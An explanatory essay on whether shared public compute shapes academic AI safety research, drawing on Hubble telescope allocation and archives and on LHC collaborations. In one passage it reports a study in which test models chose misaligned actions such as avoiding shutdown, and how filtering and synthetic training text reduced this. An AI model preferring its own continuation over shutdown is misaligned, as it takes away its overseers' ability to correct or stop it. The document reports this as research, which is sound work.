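# Does shared public compute change what academic AI safety and interpretability research gets done?

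## What shared compute is and how it could affect research

Shared compute means processors that many research groups use and none of them owns. "Compute" is shorthand for the chips, software and buildings needed to train and run AI models. It is public compute when a government pays for the machines or runs them. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) surveyed such schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and found four forms: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller regional centres, and vouchers that researchers spend with commercial cloud companies. Charities also lend machines. Other sciences have long had a similar arrangement called a user facility, a large instrument whose operators give time to visiting researchers based on competing proposals. "Allocation" means both the machine time a project gets and the process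 that grants it.

Shared compute is particularly relevant to AI safety research because frontier models (the most capable ones at any given time) come from companies with far more processors than a university can buy. A submission to a British review of the country's computing, *Future of compute review*, argues that giving academics more machine time would improve the scrutiny of commercial research. This prediction depends on what researchers do with the machines, so heavy use of a supercomputer would not show that it had come true.

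### What alignment and interpretability researchers do

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and passes it through a stack of layers to compute a probability for each possible next token. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer does to its input. They stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute for a particular input. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

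Interpretability researchers study how a model's internals produce its behaviour. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion learned numbers (parameters), answers "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and later layers turn 14 into February. Earlier work had found that the model's activations for the months lie on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, but the model doesn't find the answer by stepping around that circle. To check this, the team ran the model on the plain sum "6+8=", copied part of the activations at layer 18 and pasted them into a run on a different question about months. The model then answered February about as reliably as it answers such questions undisturbed. The addition uses just 28 neurons in that layer. *Language Models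 Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had already described a mechanism for ordinary sums in three mid-sized models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that Llama reuses its mechanism for addition to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. A model of this size fits on one GPU, so the experiment didn't need a large machine, but the researchers had to be able to read and overwrite the model's activations.

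Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models behave worse because their training text contains so much about AI behaving badly. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in the AI-related text, then gave each version thousands of short scenarios in which it chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most text about AI reduced this to 31%, and mixing in about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well reduced it to 9%. With the synthetic documents, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents, so the model had learned more than a list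 of answers. However, two-way choices are a crude test of behavior, and Tice and colleagues describe their models as well behind the frontier.

These studies used very different amounts of compute, which is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one AI processor (a GPU) running for one hour. Each full training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or 104 days on a server with eight of them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) is an interpretability study of models that researchers train to have a known quirk. Its longer training runs each used four H100s for about four hours, or 16 GPU-hours, and the whole project took about 192 GPU-hours on H100s plus 62 on an older chip. Some of the experiments in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) ran on a Mac.

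### Four things that people call access

Anyone can download, run and inspect the weights of an open-weight model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights to itself and lets outsiders use the model only on its terms. For these models, "access" has come to mean at least four things: processor time, a model's internals, the checkpoints and data from a training run, and a closed model's ordinary answers.

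Shared compute does not give academics access to the internals of closed models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported signs that the company's closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line of a couplet. Ma and Rui (2026), working at Stanford, looked for the same thing in *Where's the Plan?* but had to use open-weight models. They tested three families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. Swapping the activations there changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, where it worked in 63% of attempts at the best layer. More compute would not have let them run the same test on Claude.

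A project can lack both compute and access to model internals. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) used only 30 trials per pair of models in a key test because of limited hardware, and the confidence interval for its one positive result ran from 10% to 40%. The researchers also had no access to frontier models' internals, so they could not tell whether anything they found in small models holds in frontier ones. A compute allocation could have allowed more trials, larger open-weight models and the baseline checks that ran out of memory, but it could not have provided access to a frontier model's internals.

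Conversely, access to a model's internals does not provide the processors needed to run it. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Just to generate answers, AMD (2026) ran it on eight of its own large-memory GPUs, and a user spread it over sixteen Nvidia GPUs, as described in Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*. Software is also an obstacle. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), interpretability methods have been largely incompatible with realistic ways of running models above 10 billion parameters across several GPUs, although Ma and Rui managed simple swaps of activations in a 70-billion-parameter model.

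Finished weights also don't show how a model was trained. NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3 lists the size of its training data and how they were collected as undisclosed. Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, are valuable because researchers can start new training runs from them. Tice and colleagues started from one and added their documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last tenth of training, which captured most of the benefit. They have published their models and data, but anyone who downloads these would still need 20,000 GPU-hours for another full run. The team itself lacked the compute to repeat its runs from different random starting points.

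A closed model's ordinary answers are the easiest data to get, but they support the fewest scientific conclusions. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that a chat product may combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so outsiders cannot tell which part produced an answer. The product also changes. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in spring 2023, scores on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by as much as 60% within three months, and the two GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison are no longer available. For research on internal mechanisms, Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is never sufficient and an open-weight model is sufficient only sometimes, because some questions also require the training data or code.

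The terms AI auditors use for levels of access can mislead. Black-box access means evaluators can only ask a system questions and read its answers, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as typical of most current outside evaluations. White-box access has no single meaning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean access to activations and the ability to train the model further, and treats information about training data and the time evaluators get as separate matters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also includes the checkpoints, the data and the whole training pipeline. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 and can run it has white-box access under the narrower definition but not the wider one.

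### What would count as a change

A research agenda is the set of questions that a group or field chooses to work on. A lab that repeats last year's experiment on a model ten times larger has not changed its agenda. If a lab that had only ever adjusted already trained models begins to study how training data affect them, and would not have done so with the machines it already had, its agenda has changed. A change in one lab's agenda does not necessarily change the field's, because a question may move from one group to another.

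Independence is the freedom to choose a question, test it and publish the answer without the consent of an interested party. In AI safety, that party is usually the company whose model is being studied. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards companies can use when they give evaluators access, and note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers become more independent when they need fewer permissions, for instance when they can test a claim on a model they run themselves. But that model will seldom be the one people most want to know about. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that researchers should not have to choose between independence and relevance, and proposes a research commons with frontier-scale compute and state-of-the-art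 models. But his commons also needs companies that are willing to contribute, so researchers would again depend on their consent to use their models. A government that owns the shared compute can also be an interested party.

Reproducibility is whether others can repeat a study and get the same result. Downloading a team's released models and measuring them again takes little compute. Training the models again takes much more, so this is mainly where shared compute could make a difference. Evidence of that would be outside groups rerunning compute-heavy studies; permission to rerun them is weak evidence if nobody uses it. Shared compute could also make reproducibility worse if results came to depend on a machine that most critics cannot book.

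### Three routes from the machine to the research

The simplest way shared compute could affect research is by lowering its cost. Tice and colleagues credit three supporters with making their compute-intensive work possible, including the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which gave them time on its Isambard machines. Free GPU-hours make little difference to research that can run on a laptop. If cost is what matters, shared compute should change research agendas most where individual experiments are most expensive, and a programme that gives out small allocations should change them little.

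The rules for allocating compute also favour some research questions over others. Twenty thousand GPU-hours is enough for one training run of the kind in *Alignment Pretraining* or about a hundred projects the size of *The Model Organism Lottery*. A cap of 5,000 hours per project would rule out the training run regardless of the proposal's merit. Time limits, the choice of chips and the make-up of the selection panel can have a similar effect, even if no rule mentions a research topic. Governments can also steer research openly. Davies and Vipra recommend that they explore attaching conditions to users' access.

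Finally, the conditions of use determine who sees the data. An operator might require users to publish their checkpoints and training data, which would help groups that did not use the machine. It might instead keep sensitive material on site, or let a company that supplied a model review papers before publication. Two programmes with identical hardware could therefore have opposite effects on the independence and reproducibility of research.

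### Why a count of papers proves little

Operators of shared machines can easily count the papers their users publish, but the count alone does not show how much the machines contributed. Even if users publish twice as much as other researchers, the groups that won machine time may have been larger, better funded or more ambitious to begin with, and would have published more anyway (a selection effect). Comparing heavy and light users also partly compares topics, because some topics need far more computing than others. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), an analysis of 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing, controls for topic for this reason. Records of how much computing researchers used are also unreliable. In a survey for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), for 65 of 140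 papers, the first author reported using more GPUs than the paper had stated.

Difference-in-differences, a standard remedy, compares the change in a group that gained access with the change in a similar group that did not. In an invented example, twenty labs apply for time on a shared machine and ten get it. The table shows how many papers on the internals of large models each group of ten publishes in a year.

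| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labs with machine time | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| Ten labs without | 2 | 4 | +2 |

If we compare the two sets of labs in the later year, the machine appears to have added five papers. The estimate falls to three if we compare only the labs with machine time, before and after. But the labs without machine time also published two more papers than before, perhaps because the subject had become fashionable or better open-weight models had come out. Subtracting those two from the three leaves an estimated effect of one paper.

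The estimated effect of one paper assumes that both groups of labs would have gained the same number of papers without the machine. That assumption fails if, for example, a lab applied because it had just hired three people, since it would probably have published more anyway. The result also depends on how growth is measured. In percentage terms, output grew by 50% at the labs with machine time and by 100% at the others, which makes the apparent effect negative. Twenty labs is also a very small sample.

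The method can underestimate the machine's effect when labs share their models. If the winning labs release theirs, as Tice and colleagues did, the losing labs can study them too and produce more research. This narrows the gap between the two groups, so the measured effect is small even though this is when the machine has changed the most research.

Researchers' own accounts are the other common kind of evidence. They address what would have happened without shared compute, but they are hard to weigh. In its acknowledgements, *Alignment Pretraining* credits the supercomputer with making the work possible, and it uses nearly the same words to credit a handful of essays, several makers of open-source software and the partners who supplied data. All of these credits may well be accurate, but they don't show how much a different or smaller machine would have changed the team's choice of research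 question.

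## Telescope time and public astronomical archives

American astronomers have argued since the 1950s over who should own and use the largest telescopes. At first, universities and wealthy donors paid for the best ones. The federal government then built national observatories and, with the European Space Agency, the Hubble Space Telescope. Any astronomer can apply to use Hubble, and its data go into a public archive. Because astronomy has decades of records on applications and papers, it is a better field than AI for studying the long-run effects of a shared instrument.

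### From private observatories to national ones

In the 1950s the world's most powerful telescope was the 200-inch on Mount Palomar in California. Rockefeller money paid for it, and a small group of astronomers got almost all of its observing time (McCray 2003, *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory*). Most big observatories gave time mainly to their own staff and kept some nights for visiting astronomers.

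What astronomers could study therefore depended partly on who employed them. Jesse Greenstein, who ran astronomy at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had ample telescope time at Palomar and used it to study white dwarfs (the faint remnants of stars) and the chemical make-up of stars. His Harvard classmate Leo Goldberg worked at Michigan and Harvard, which had no large telescopes of their own, and studied the Sun, later with satellites. These two careers are weak evidence, because Goldberg might have chosen to study the Sun anyway.

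In 1958 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began building a national observatory on Kitt Peak in Arizona. Anyone could apply for telescope time, which went to the best proposals. McCray (2013), in *To Have and/or To Have Not*, quotes a former observatory director who divided the profession into "haves" and "have nots". Kitt Peak gave the have-nots a few nights of data a year and somewhere to train students. It opened observational astronomy to more people, but for its first decade or so it had only small and medium-sized telescopes, so work that needed the largest mirrors stayed with the private observatories. McCray follows people and institutions and does not count research topics, so his history is better evidence about who could observe than about how the field's questions changed.

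Goldberg became Kitt Peak's director in 1971 and wanted a national telescope 25 metres across, with 25 times Palomar's light-collecting area. Greenstein, who favoured what he called "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite", chaired the board that oversaw Kitt Peak and opposed the plan. He also objected to the cost of national facilities. By the end of the 1960s NSF was spending over $10 million a year on the optical ones, far more than it spent on university astronomy. Many have-nots had little interest in a giant telescope either. *Size does matter in the mirror*, Ince's review of McCray's book *Giant Telescopes*, reports McCray's view that American university astronomers would probably have chosen a one-metre telescope for every department over some of the recent giants.

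The plan for a 25-metre telescope was scaled down to 15 metres and never funded. Meanwhile, the Keck Foundation gave Caltech $70 million in 1984 for a private 10-metre telescope in Hawaii. In 2001 private institutions still controlled more than three quarters of the light-collecting area available to American astronomers. In a later letter, *National observatories contention continues*, McCray finds it hard to name other areas of postwar science in which the national facilities were smaller than the private ones.

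Private ownership of telescopes limited outsiders less than a company's ownership of a closed AI model does. Anyone with a large enough telescope could check Caltech's results by observing the same stars.

### Public nights on private telescopes

Because the largest telescopes stayed private, NSF began to trade for time on them. Its Telescope System Instrumentation Program paid for new instruments on telescopes at least six metres across, and in return the observatory gave the public nights worth half the grant. Keck Observatory won the first two awards, together worth $3.89 million, and owed 41 nights. Physics Today's *Keck Doors Opened* (2002) gives the value of a Keck night as $47,400, so the 41 nights were worth about $1.94 million. Any astronomer in the US could compete for these nights over roughly two years.

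Under the programme, Keck provided 92 nights between 2006 and 2009, only a few per cent of the total on its two telescopes. In June 2024, NOIRLab's *Available Facilities*, the national observatory's list of telescopes open to applicants, included five nights at Keck and five on the two Magellan telescopes in Chile, which may or may not have come from the same programme. A few nights are enough to observe a short list of targets, but not to carry out a survey that takes months. Keck also kept the instruments, so its own astronomers benefited from the public grant on all the other nights.

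### How astronomers get time on Hubble

Hubble, launched in 1990, gave have-not astronomers a first-rate instrument. AstroBetter's *Review of Book about Gemini Observatory* (2012) describes how they moved from Kitt Peak to Hubble during the 1990s, partly because Hubble time came with money to analyse the data. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which runs the telescope's science programme, distributed $145,000 in research grants in 1990 and $38 million in 2023, according to STScI's *By the Numbers*. Any change in what these astronomers studied could therefore be due to the money as well as the telescope.

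Astronomers apply for time on the Hubble Space Telescope in yearly rounds. For the 2026 round, Cycle 34, STScI received 884 proposals from 3,511 people in 53 countries (Hamanowicz 2026, *HST Cycle 34*). Of these, 780 asked for regular observing time, which STScI counts in orbits of the telescope around the Earth. They requested 20,487 orbits in total, about 7.5 times the number available. The 354 smallest requests made up 45% of these proposals but 13% of the orbits requested, while 41 large ones made up a quarter of the orbits.

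In *HST Cycle 34 External Panelist Orientation*, Peeples (2026) describes how Hubble proposals are reviewed. Most requests for 15 orbits or fewer go to outside reviewers, who work separately and grade each proposal from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). Peeples tells them to expect each one to take 30 to 45 minutes. STScI averages the grades, ranks the proposals in each field and recommends the highest-ranked. Medium-sized requests go to eight specialist panels, which first sort them by preliminary grades, then discuss the remaining proposals by video and grade them again. The chairs and vice-chairs of those panels form a committee that reviews the largest requests and the balance of the whole programme. Reviewers consider a proposal's value to its own speciality and to astronomy in general.

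For the smaller proposals, the number of orbits each field receives depends on how many its applicants request. *STScI Announces the JWST Cycle 5 General Observer Program* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the James Webb Space Telescope, Hubble's larger successor, with the selected programs spread across topics in a way that matches the proposals. Reviewers therefore choose mainly between projects within a field, and applicants largely determine how much time the field gets. If more astronomers ask to study planets around other stars, that subject receives more time without any official making it a priority.

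Most proposals for time on the Hubble and Webb telescopes are rejected. The number of Hubble proposals for each one approved has ranged from 2.1 in Cycle 6 to 12.5 in Cycle 26. In Cycle 33, STScI approved 151 of 833, according to its *2025 in Review*. Webb time is harder to get. In its Cycle 5, astronomers requested 101,751 hours when about 8,000 were available, and 254 of 2,855 proposals (9%) succeeded.

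### The charge that panels favour safe projects

Such long odds could lead panels to choose projects that are sure to work. STScI's director can bypass the panels by awarding discretionary time, for which astronomers apply separately, according to STScI's *HST Proposal Categories*. The best-known example is the Hubble Deep Field, for which the director, Robert Williams, had Hubble spend ten days in December 1995 photographing a small patch of sky that looked almost empty. The image revealed thousands of faint galaxies. SpaceNews reported in 2011 that one of Hubble's five most referenced papers was about early galaxy formation in the Deep Field.

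The Hubble Deep Field shows that a director with discretionary telescope time can make an unusual project happen, but not that a panel would have refused the project. It is also famous because it worked, so a fair test would include projects the director backed that failed.

Shaw, Novacescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the MAST Data Archive*, compare discretionary programmes with those chosen through the ordinary competition across Hubble's history. The median discretionary programme led to 3 papers and the median competitive one to 4, with 145 citations in each case. This suggests that directors choose about as well as panels do. However, Shaw and colleagues, who mostly work at STScI, moved a few early discretionary programmes into a separate Treasury category, for large programmes whose data serve many users. The comparison therefore leaves out the Deep Field, the director's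 most famous success. A median is also a poor measure of risky research, where most projects may disappoint and a few may do well enough to make up for them. Among papers that use Hubble data, the most cited tenth receive about half of all citations.

Panels do sometimes approve very large surveys. Treasury programmes normally go through competitive review, and one of them, the galaxy survey CANDELS, accounts for about 8% of all citations to Hubble papers. But the Deep Field had already shown that such surveys could produce valuable results, so approving CANDELS was less risky. About 88% of Hubble's observing programmes up to Cycle 29 have produced at least one paper. The rate could be this high because panels are cautious or because Hubble's images are nearly always useful for something. To find out which, someone would have to trace what happened to the ideas that panels rejected.

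Directors can also use discretionary time to set research priorities. In 2025 STScI's director consulted other astronomers and then began a large search with Hubble and Webb for atmospheres on rocky planets.

### Hiding the applicants' names

Hubble's reviewers used to know who had written each proposal. Strolger's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* reports that proposals led by men succeeded more often than those led by women every year from 2001 to 2017. Kirk, a management researcher who studied the reviews, gives success rates of 23% for men and 19% for women over Cycles 11 to 27, which include the first anonymous rounds.

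STScI hid applicants' names in stages. Its early attempts included taking names off the front page, using initials and listing the team alphabetically (University of Colorado Boulder, 2020). In 2018 it removed all identifying information. Applicants now have to avoid taking credit for their earlier research in the proposal, and they describe their qualifications in a separate document (*Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*, Physics Today).

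Women in Academia Report's *Eliminating Names From Research Proposals Boosts Women's Acceptance Rates* (2020) reports that men had a 5% advantage before 2014 and a 3% advantage under partial anonymity, while women had a 1% advantage under full anonymity. It also reports that women's success rate rose from 18% to 30%, but the 30% figure is hard to believe because only about 8% of all proposals succeeded in Cycle 26, the first fully anonymous round.

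The gap between men's and women's success rates is more useful than either rate alone, because changes that affect everyone partly cancel out. But the gap also shrinks when success rates fall. At Kirk's rates, men succeed about 1.2 times as often as women, a gap of four percentage points. If 8% of proposals succeed, the same ratio gives a gap of about 1.5 points. Tougher competition could therefore explain some of the narrowing but could not put women ahead, although a one-point lead could easily be chance.

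Individual reviewers' grades are better evidence. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, found that male reviewers rated proposals led by women significantly worse than those led by men before STScI began hiding names, but not afterwards. They also found that women's proposals were significantly more likely to succeed in the five cycles after the change than in the eleven before. STScI changed the rules for everyone at once, so no comparison group remained under the old system.

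Later results were more mixed. According to slides published by ESA, the gap had narrowed but not closed, and women who earned their doctorates before 2000 did no better than before, or did worse. First-time applicants did significantly better. Their gains may matter more for research agendas if they bring different questions, but success rates alone can't show whether they do.

### The archive and the exclusive-use period

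A team that wins telescope time usually has exclusive use of its data for a limited period, after which STScI makes the data public in the Mikulski Archive for Space Telescopes (MAST). STScI cut Hubble's maximum exclusive period from 12 months to six in Cycle 25. Webb's default is one year under STScI's *Policy 2*, but large and Treasury programmes have no exclusive period unless the team can justify one, according to STScI's *JWST Data Rights and Duplications*.

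Anyone can use most of MAST without an account. It holds more than a billion files, including images that STScI has corrected for instrument effects. For Hubble and Webb it also offers the raw data and open-source processing software, so a critic can repeat an analysis from the beginning without winning telescope time. Keeping the archive usable takes staff and steady funding, which NASA and its partners have provided for decades.

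Astronomers published 42 papers using Hubble data in 1991 and 1,072 in 2024. By 1998, papers by people outside the original observing teams had begun to outnumber the teams' own, according to earlier studies that Shaw and colleagues cite. In their summary, Shaw and colleagues put the current ratio at more than three to one. Elsewhere they say only that archive users and mixed groups combined produce more than twice as many papers as the original teams, which is the safer figure.

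STScI's *Paper Counts* gives yearly figures for Webb, which began science operations in July 2022. "Both" covers papers that combine a team's own data with archive data.

| Year | Original observers | Archive users | Both | Not assigned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 26 | 1 | 0 | 51 |
| 2023 | 244 | 141 | 12 | 3 | 400 |
| 2024 | 420 | 229 | 103 | 10 | 762 |

In 2024, archive users alone wrote 30% of Webb papers, and 44% of papers used archive data at least in part. These numbers probably understate the archive's role because, under the rules in STScI's *Steps for Identifying Mission Papers*, a paper counts as the original observers' work if any author was on the proposal, even if the paper appears ten years later and addresses a new question.

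Some archive papers might have appeared anyway if the researchers had won telescope time of their own. Others could not have, such as a 2023 paper that used observations from 1,652 separate Hubble programmes, more than any team could hope to win. The archive therefore lets astronomers study new questions, as well as letting more people work on old ones.

Telescope data are unusually easy to reuse because an image taken to study one galaxy also records everything else in view. Most computing jobs produce nothing as reusable, though a trained model can be an exception if its makers also release the checkpoints and training data.

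### Whether to end exclusive use on Webb

NASA has considered making all of Webb's data public immediately. According to *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*, it could not do this alone because its agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specify a one-year exclusive period.

The main argument for the change is that it would help astronomers who did not get telescope time. Mercedes Lopez-Morales, then chair of the committee that represents Webb's users, made this point in remarks quoted by Photonics Online (2023), but also warned that the change could conflict with NASA's efforts to widen the pool of astronomers. Teams with fewer staff might lose the race to analyse the data they had proposed to collect. An astronomer writing in Scientific American defends the exclusive period because it lets teams work carefully without fear of others poaching their results.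 Jackie Faherty, an astrophysicist at the American Museum of Natural History, told Michigan Public (2023) that she fully supports open access but disliked the pressure of working on early Webb data that everyone could see.

Hubble provides a partial test of these fears. If a shorter exclusive period makes teams rush, they should have published their first papers faster once STScI halved it. Shaw and colleagues found that the median time from a programme's last observation to its first paper had been falling slowly anyway, from about 2.1 years in the earliest cycles to 1.6 in recent ones, with no clear effect from the cut. That gap now tends to be about three times the exclusive period, so rivals have the data for months before the first paper appears, yet the original team usually writes it. But Hubble teams could still have up to six months' head start, and the speed of publication does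 not measure how careful the work was.

STScI quickly released the data from Webb's early programmes, and other astronomers have made much use of them. The median early programme led to 18 papers, against 2 for an ordinary one, although both kinds received about the same telescope time on average. Some of that difference must arise because these were among the first data from a new telescope and astronomers have had longer to use them.

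NASA and STScI have so far let teams with smaller Webb programmes keep exclusive use of their data for a limited period. In the Cycle 4 rules, STScI kept the 12-month default and mentioned discussions about a shorter but non-zero period. In Cycle 5, these teams could choose three or six months, or give up exclusive use. NASA's next large telescope, Roman, has no exclusive period. It will spend most of its time on surveys that the astronomical community designed, so no single team can claim the data.

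## Particle accelerators used by large collaborations and by visiting groups

Particle accelerators bring charged particles close to the speed of light, and scientists share them in two ways. At a collider, two beams meet head-on, and a few very large teams study the debris for decades. The members of each team have to agree on what their detector records. At a synchrotron light source, electrons circling in a ring give off intense X-rays, which thousands of small groups use to study samples they bring. Each group picks its own question and competes for time, as astronomers do for Hubble.

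### Checking a result when there is only one collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. It collides protons at energies that no other machine can reach, so no outside laboratory can repeat its experiments. Its two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, sit at different points on the ring. Each had a team of more than 3,000 people in 2016, according to Quanta Magazine's *What No New Particles Means for Physics* (2016).

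The two teams look for many of the same particles with different equipment. CMS, for example, measures a photon's energy with lead tungstate crystals, and ATLAS uses lead plates in liquid argon. A fault that produces a false signal in one detector is therefore unlikely to produce the same signal in the other. But the teams are not completely independent. In 2015 both simulated collisions with Pythia and Sherpa, so an error in that software could have misled both.

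Physicists also try to settle their analysis before they see the relevant data. In *Search for resonant production of high-mass photon pairs in proton-proton collisions* (2016), the CMS Collaboration used simulated collisions to set its selection rules before looking at real collisions in the mass range it was searching. Otherwise the team could have adjusted the rules, even unintentionally, until a small bump in the data looked like a large one.

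Before a paper goes to a journal, members of the collaboration who did not do the analysis review it. They know the detector better than any outside referee, but they also share the credit for a discovery. Under a policy CERN adopted in 2020, collaborations there begin releasing research data about five years after collecting them. Anyone can then repeat an analysis using the released data, but they can't rerun the collisions.

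### The excess near 750 GeV

A difficult case for these safeguards came in December 2015. Both teams had been looking for unknown particles that decay into two photons. Physicists can calculate the mass of such a particle from the energies and directions of the photons, so a new particle would appear as extra photon pairs at one mass, above a smoothly falling background. Both teams found extra pairs near 750 GeV, about six times the mass of the Higgs boson.

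Physicists express the strength of an excess in standard deviations, or sigma. The local significance reflects how often the background alone would produce an excess that large at that mass. The global significance also accounts for the team having searched many masses, any of which could have shown an excess by chance. In *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV* (2016), the ATLAS Collaboration reported a local significance of 3.9 sigma in the stronger of its two searches, or odds of about 1 in 20,000. The global significance was 2.1 sigma, or about 1 in 56. By convention, particle physicists claim a discovery at 5 sigma, or about 1 in 3.5 million.

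| Data | Local significance near 750 GeV | Global significance |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2015 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| CMS, 2012 and 2015 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| ATLAS, 2015 and 2016 | 2.3 | below 1 |
| CMS, 2016 | no excess | – |

The global figures, which look unimpressive, leave out the agreement between the detectors. Once ATLAS had a bump at 750 GeV, a second one at the same mass in CMS was much less likely to be chance than a bump at an arbitrary mass. Science 2.0's *So, by now we all know it* (2016) makes this point and notes that the two teams had analysed their data independently. The Higgs boson had also first appeared as a modest excess of photon pairs, in 2011.

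Data from 2016 showed that the bump near 750 GeV was a statistical fluctuation. The LHC delivered nearly four times as much data that year as in 2015, and the significance of a real signal grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. ATLAS had by then reprocessed its 2015 data with improved software, which reduced its excess to 3.4 sigma. If a particle had produced that excess, the combined 2015 and 2016 data should have shown about 7 sigma. *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (Lenzi, 2016) reported 2.3 sigma. CMS applied the same selection rules as before and found nothing near 750 GeV (*Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*, 2016).

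The safeguards kept both teams from claiming a discovery. CMS had called its excess "modest" and said more data were needed. But a second detector and a fixed analysis mainly protect against faulty equipment and wishful analysis. They make a coincidence less likely but don't rule it out, and only more running time could show whether the excess was real. AI researchers face the same limit when they can do only one training run.

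Theorists wrote about 500 papers on what the particle might be without waiting for the extra data, according to Commissariat (2016) in *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump*. Vice's *The Dark Cloud of High Energy Physics* gives the number as 547. Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, told Commissariat that "theorists should have known better". In their defence, Commissariat points out that theory has predicted many particles long before anyone found them.

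These papers show that a shared machine can change what people who never use it work on, since a theorist needed only the published plots. It is harder to say how much other work the papers displaced. Backović's *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* treats such bursts as common in particle physics, so some of these theorists might have pursued another topic instead. It models interest and available ideas as both declining over time, and the diversion was short for at least some of the theorists. By August 2016, the theorist Nathaniel Craig was telling Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues were returning to the question of why the LHC had found no new physics.

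### Collisions that nobody records

Astronomers can return to old images in Hubble's archive to study new questions, but LHC physicists discard nearly all their collisions and can return only to the ones they kept. In *Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (2024), the CMS Collaboration explains why. Bunches of protons cross inside the detector up to 30 million times a second, and a system called the trigger has to decide immediately which crossings to keep. Its first stage, built from custom electronics, takes about four millionths of a second and passes on at most 100,000 crossings a second, because the detector can't be read out any faster. A computer farm then examines those more closely. In 2018 it sent about 1,000 a second to the standard data stream, or about one in 30,000 of the original crossings.

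The trigger therefore selects which collisions to record, much as an allocation panel selects which proposals get telescope time. Ordinary collisions produce huge numbers of low-energy particles, so physicists usually set minimum energies to keep the rate manageable. *DECADE* (2025) describes the underlying assumption that interesting collisions produce particles with higher mass or momentum than the background. If a new particle is light and interacts weakly, the trigger may discard the evidence, and no later analysis can recover it.

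Improving the machine can make this worse. By 2011 the LHC was producing collisions faster, so CMS had to tighten its trigger, and searches for lighter particles that decay into two jets (sprays of particles) became impossible. Some members got around the limit by storing only the trigger software's reconstructed jets for these collisions, which took up about a hundredth of the usual space. CMS calls this "scouting". In "parking", CMS stores full data and processes them months later, when computers are free. The table shows typical figures for 2018.

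| Stream | Crossings kept per second | Megabytes per second | What CMS stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,000 | 1,000 | Full detector data, processed within days |
| Parking | 3,000 | 2,000 | Full detector data, processed later |
| Scouting | 5,000 | 40 | Reconstructed particles only |

Scouting let CMS search for particles that decay into pairs of muons (heavier relatives of the electron) at masses below 40 GeV. With scouting, however, nobody can go back to the raw data to check how the software identified a muon. Neither technique recovers what the first stage of the trigger rejects.

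CMS has since added two machine-learning programs to that first stage. They are trained on an unselected sample of collisions and pick out unusual ones, without using a description of what a new particle should look like. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that they selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. The collisions that no other trigger would have kept took up less than 1% of the first stage's capacity. Familiar particles such as the Z boson stand out clearly among the selected collisions, so the programs do find energetic and rare events. Physicists have not yet searched these data for new particles. *DECADE* notes that machine-learning detectors of this kind often work well only at high momentum, so the approach may also inherit the old bias.

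Teams that train AI models make a comparable choice when they decide which checkpoints to save. Other researchers can study how a model changed during training only at the checkpoints the team kept. The loss is less final than at the LHC, because a team with the data, the code and enough GPU-hours could train the model again.

### What a "CERN for AI" would borrow

Several European researchers and politicians want a large public AI laboratory modelled on CERN. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, quotes her in *CERN for AI* and argues that competing in large general-purpose models takes more money than any single European player can invest. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, it estimated that matching the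 leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips.

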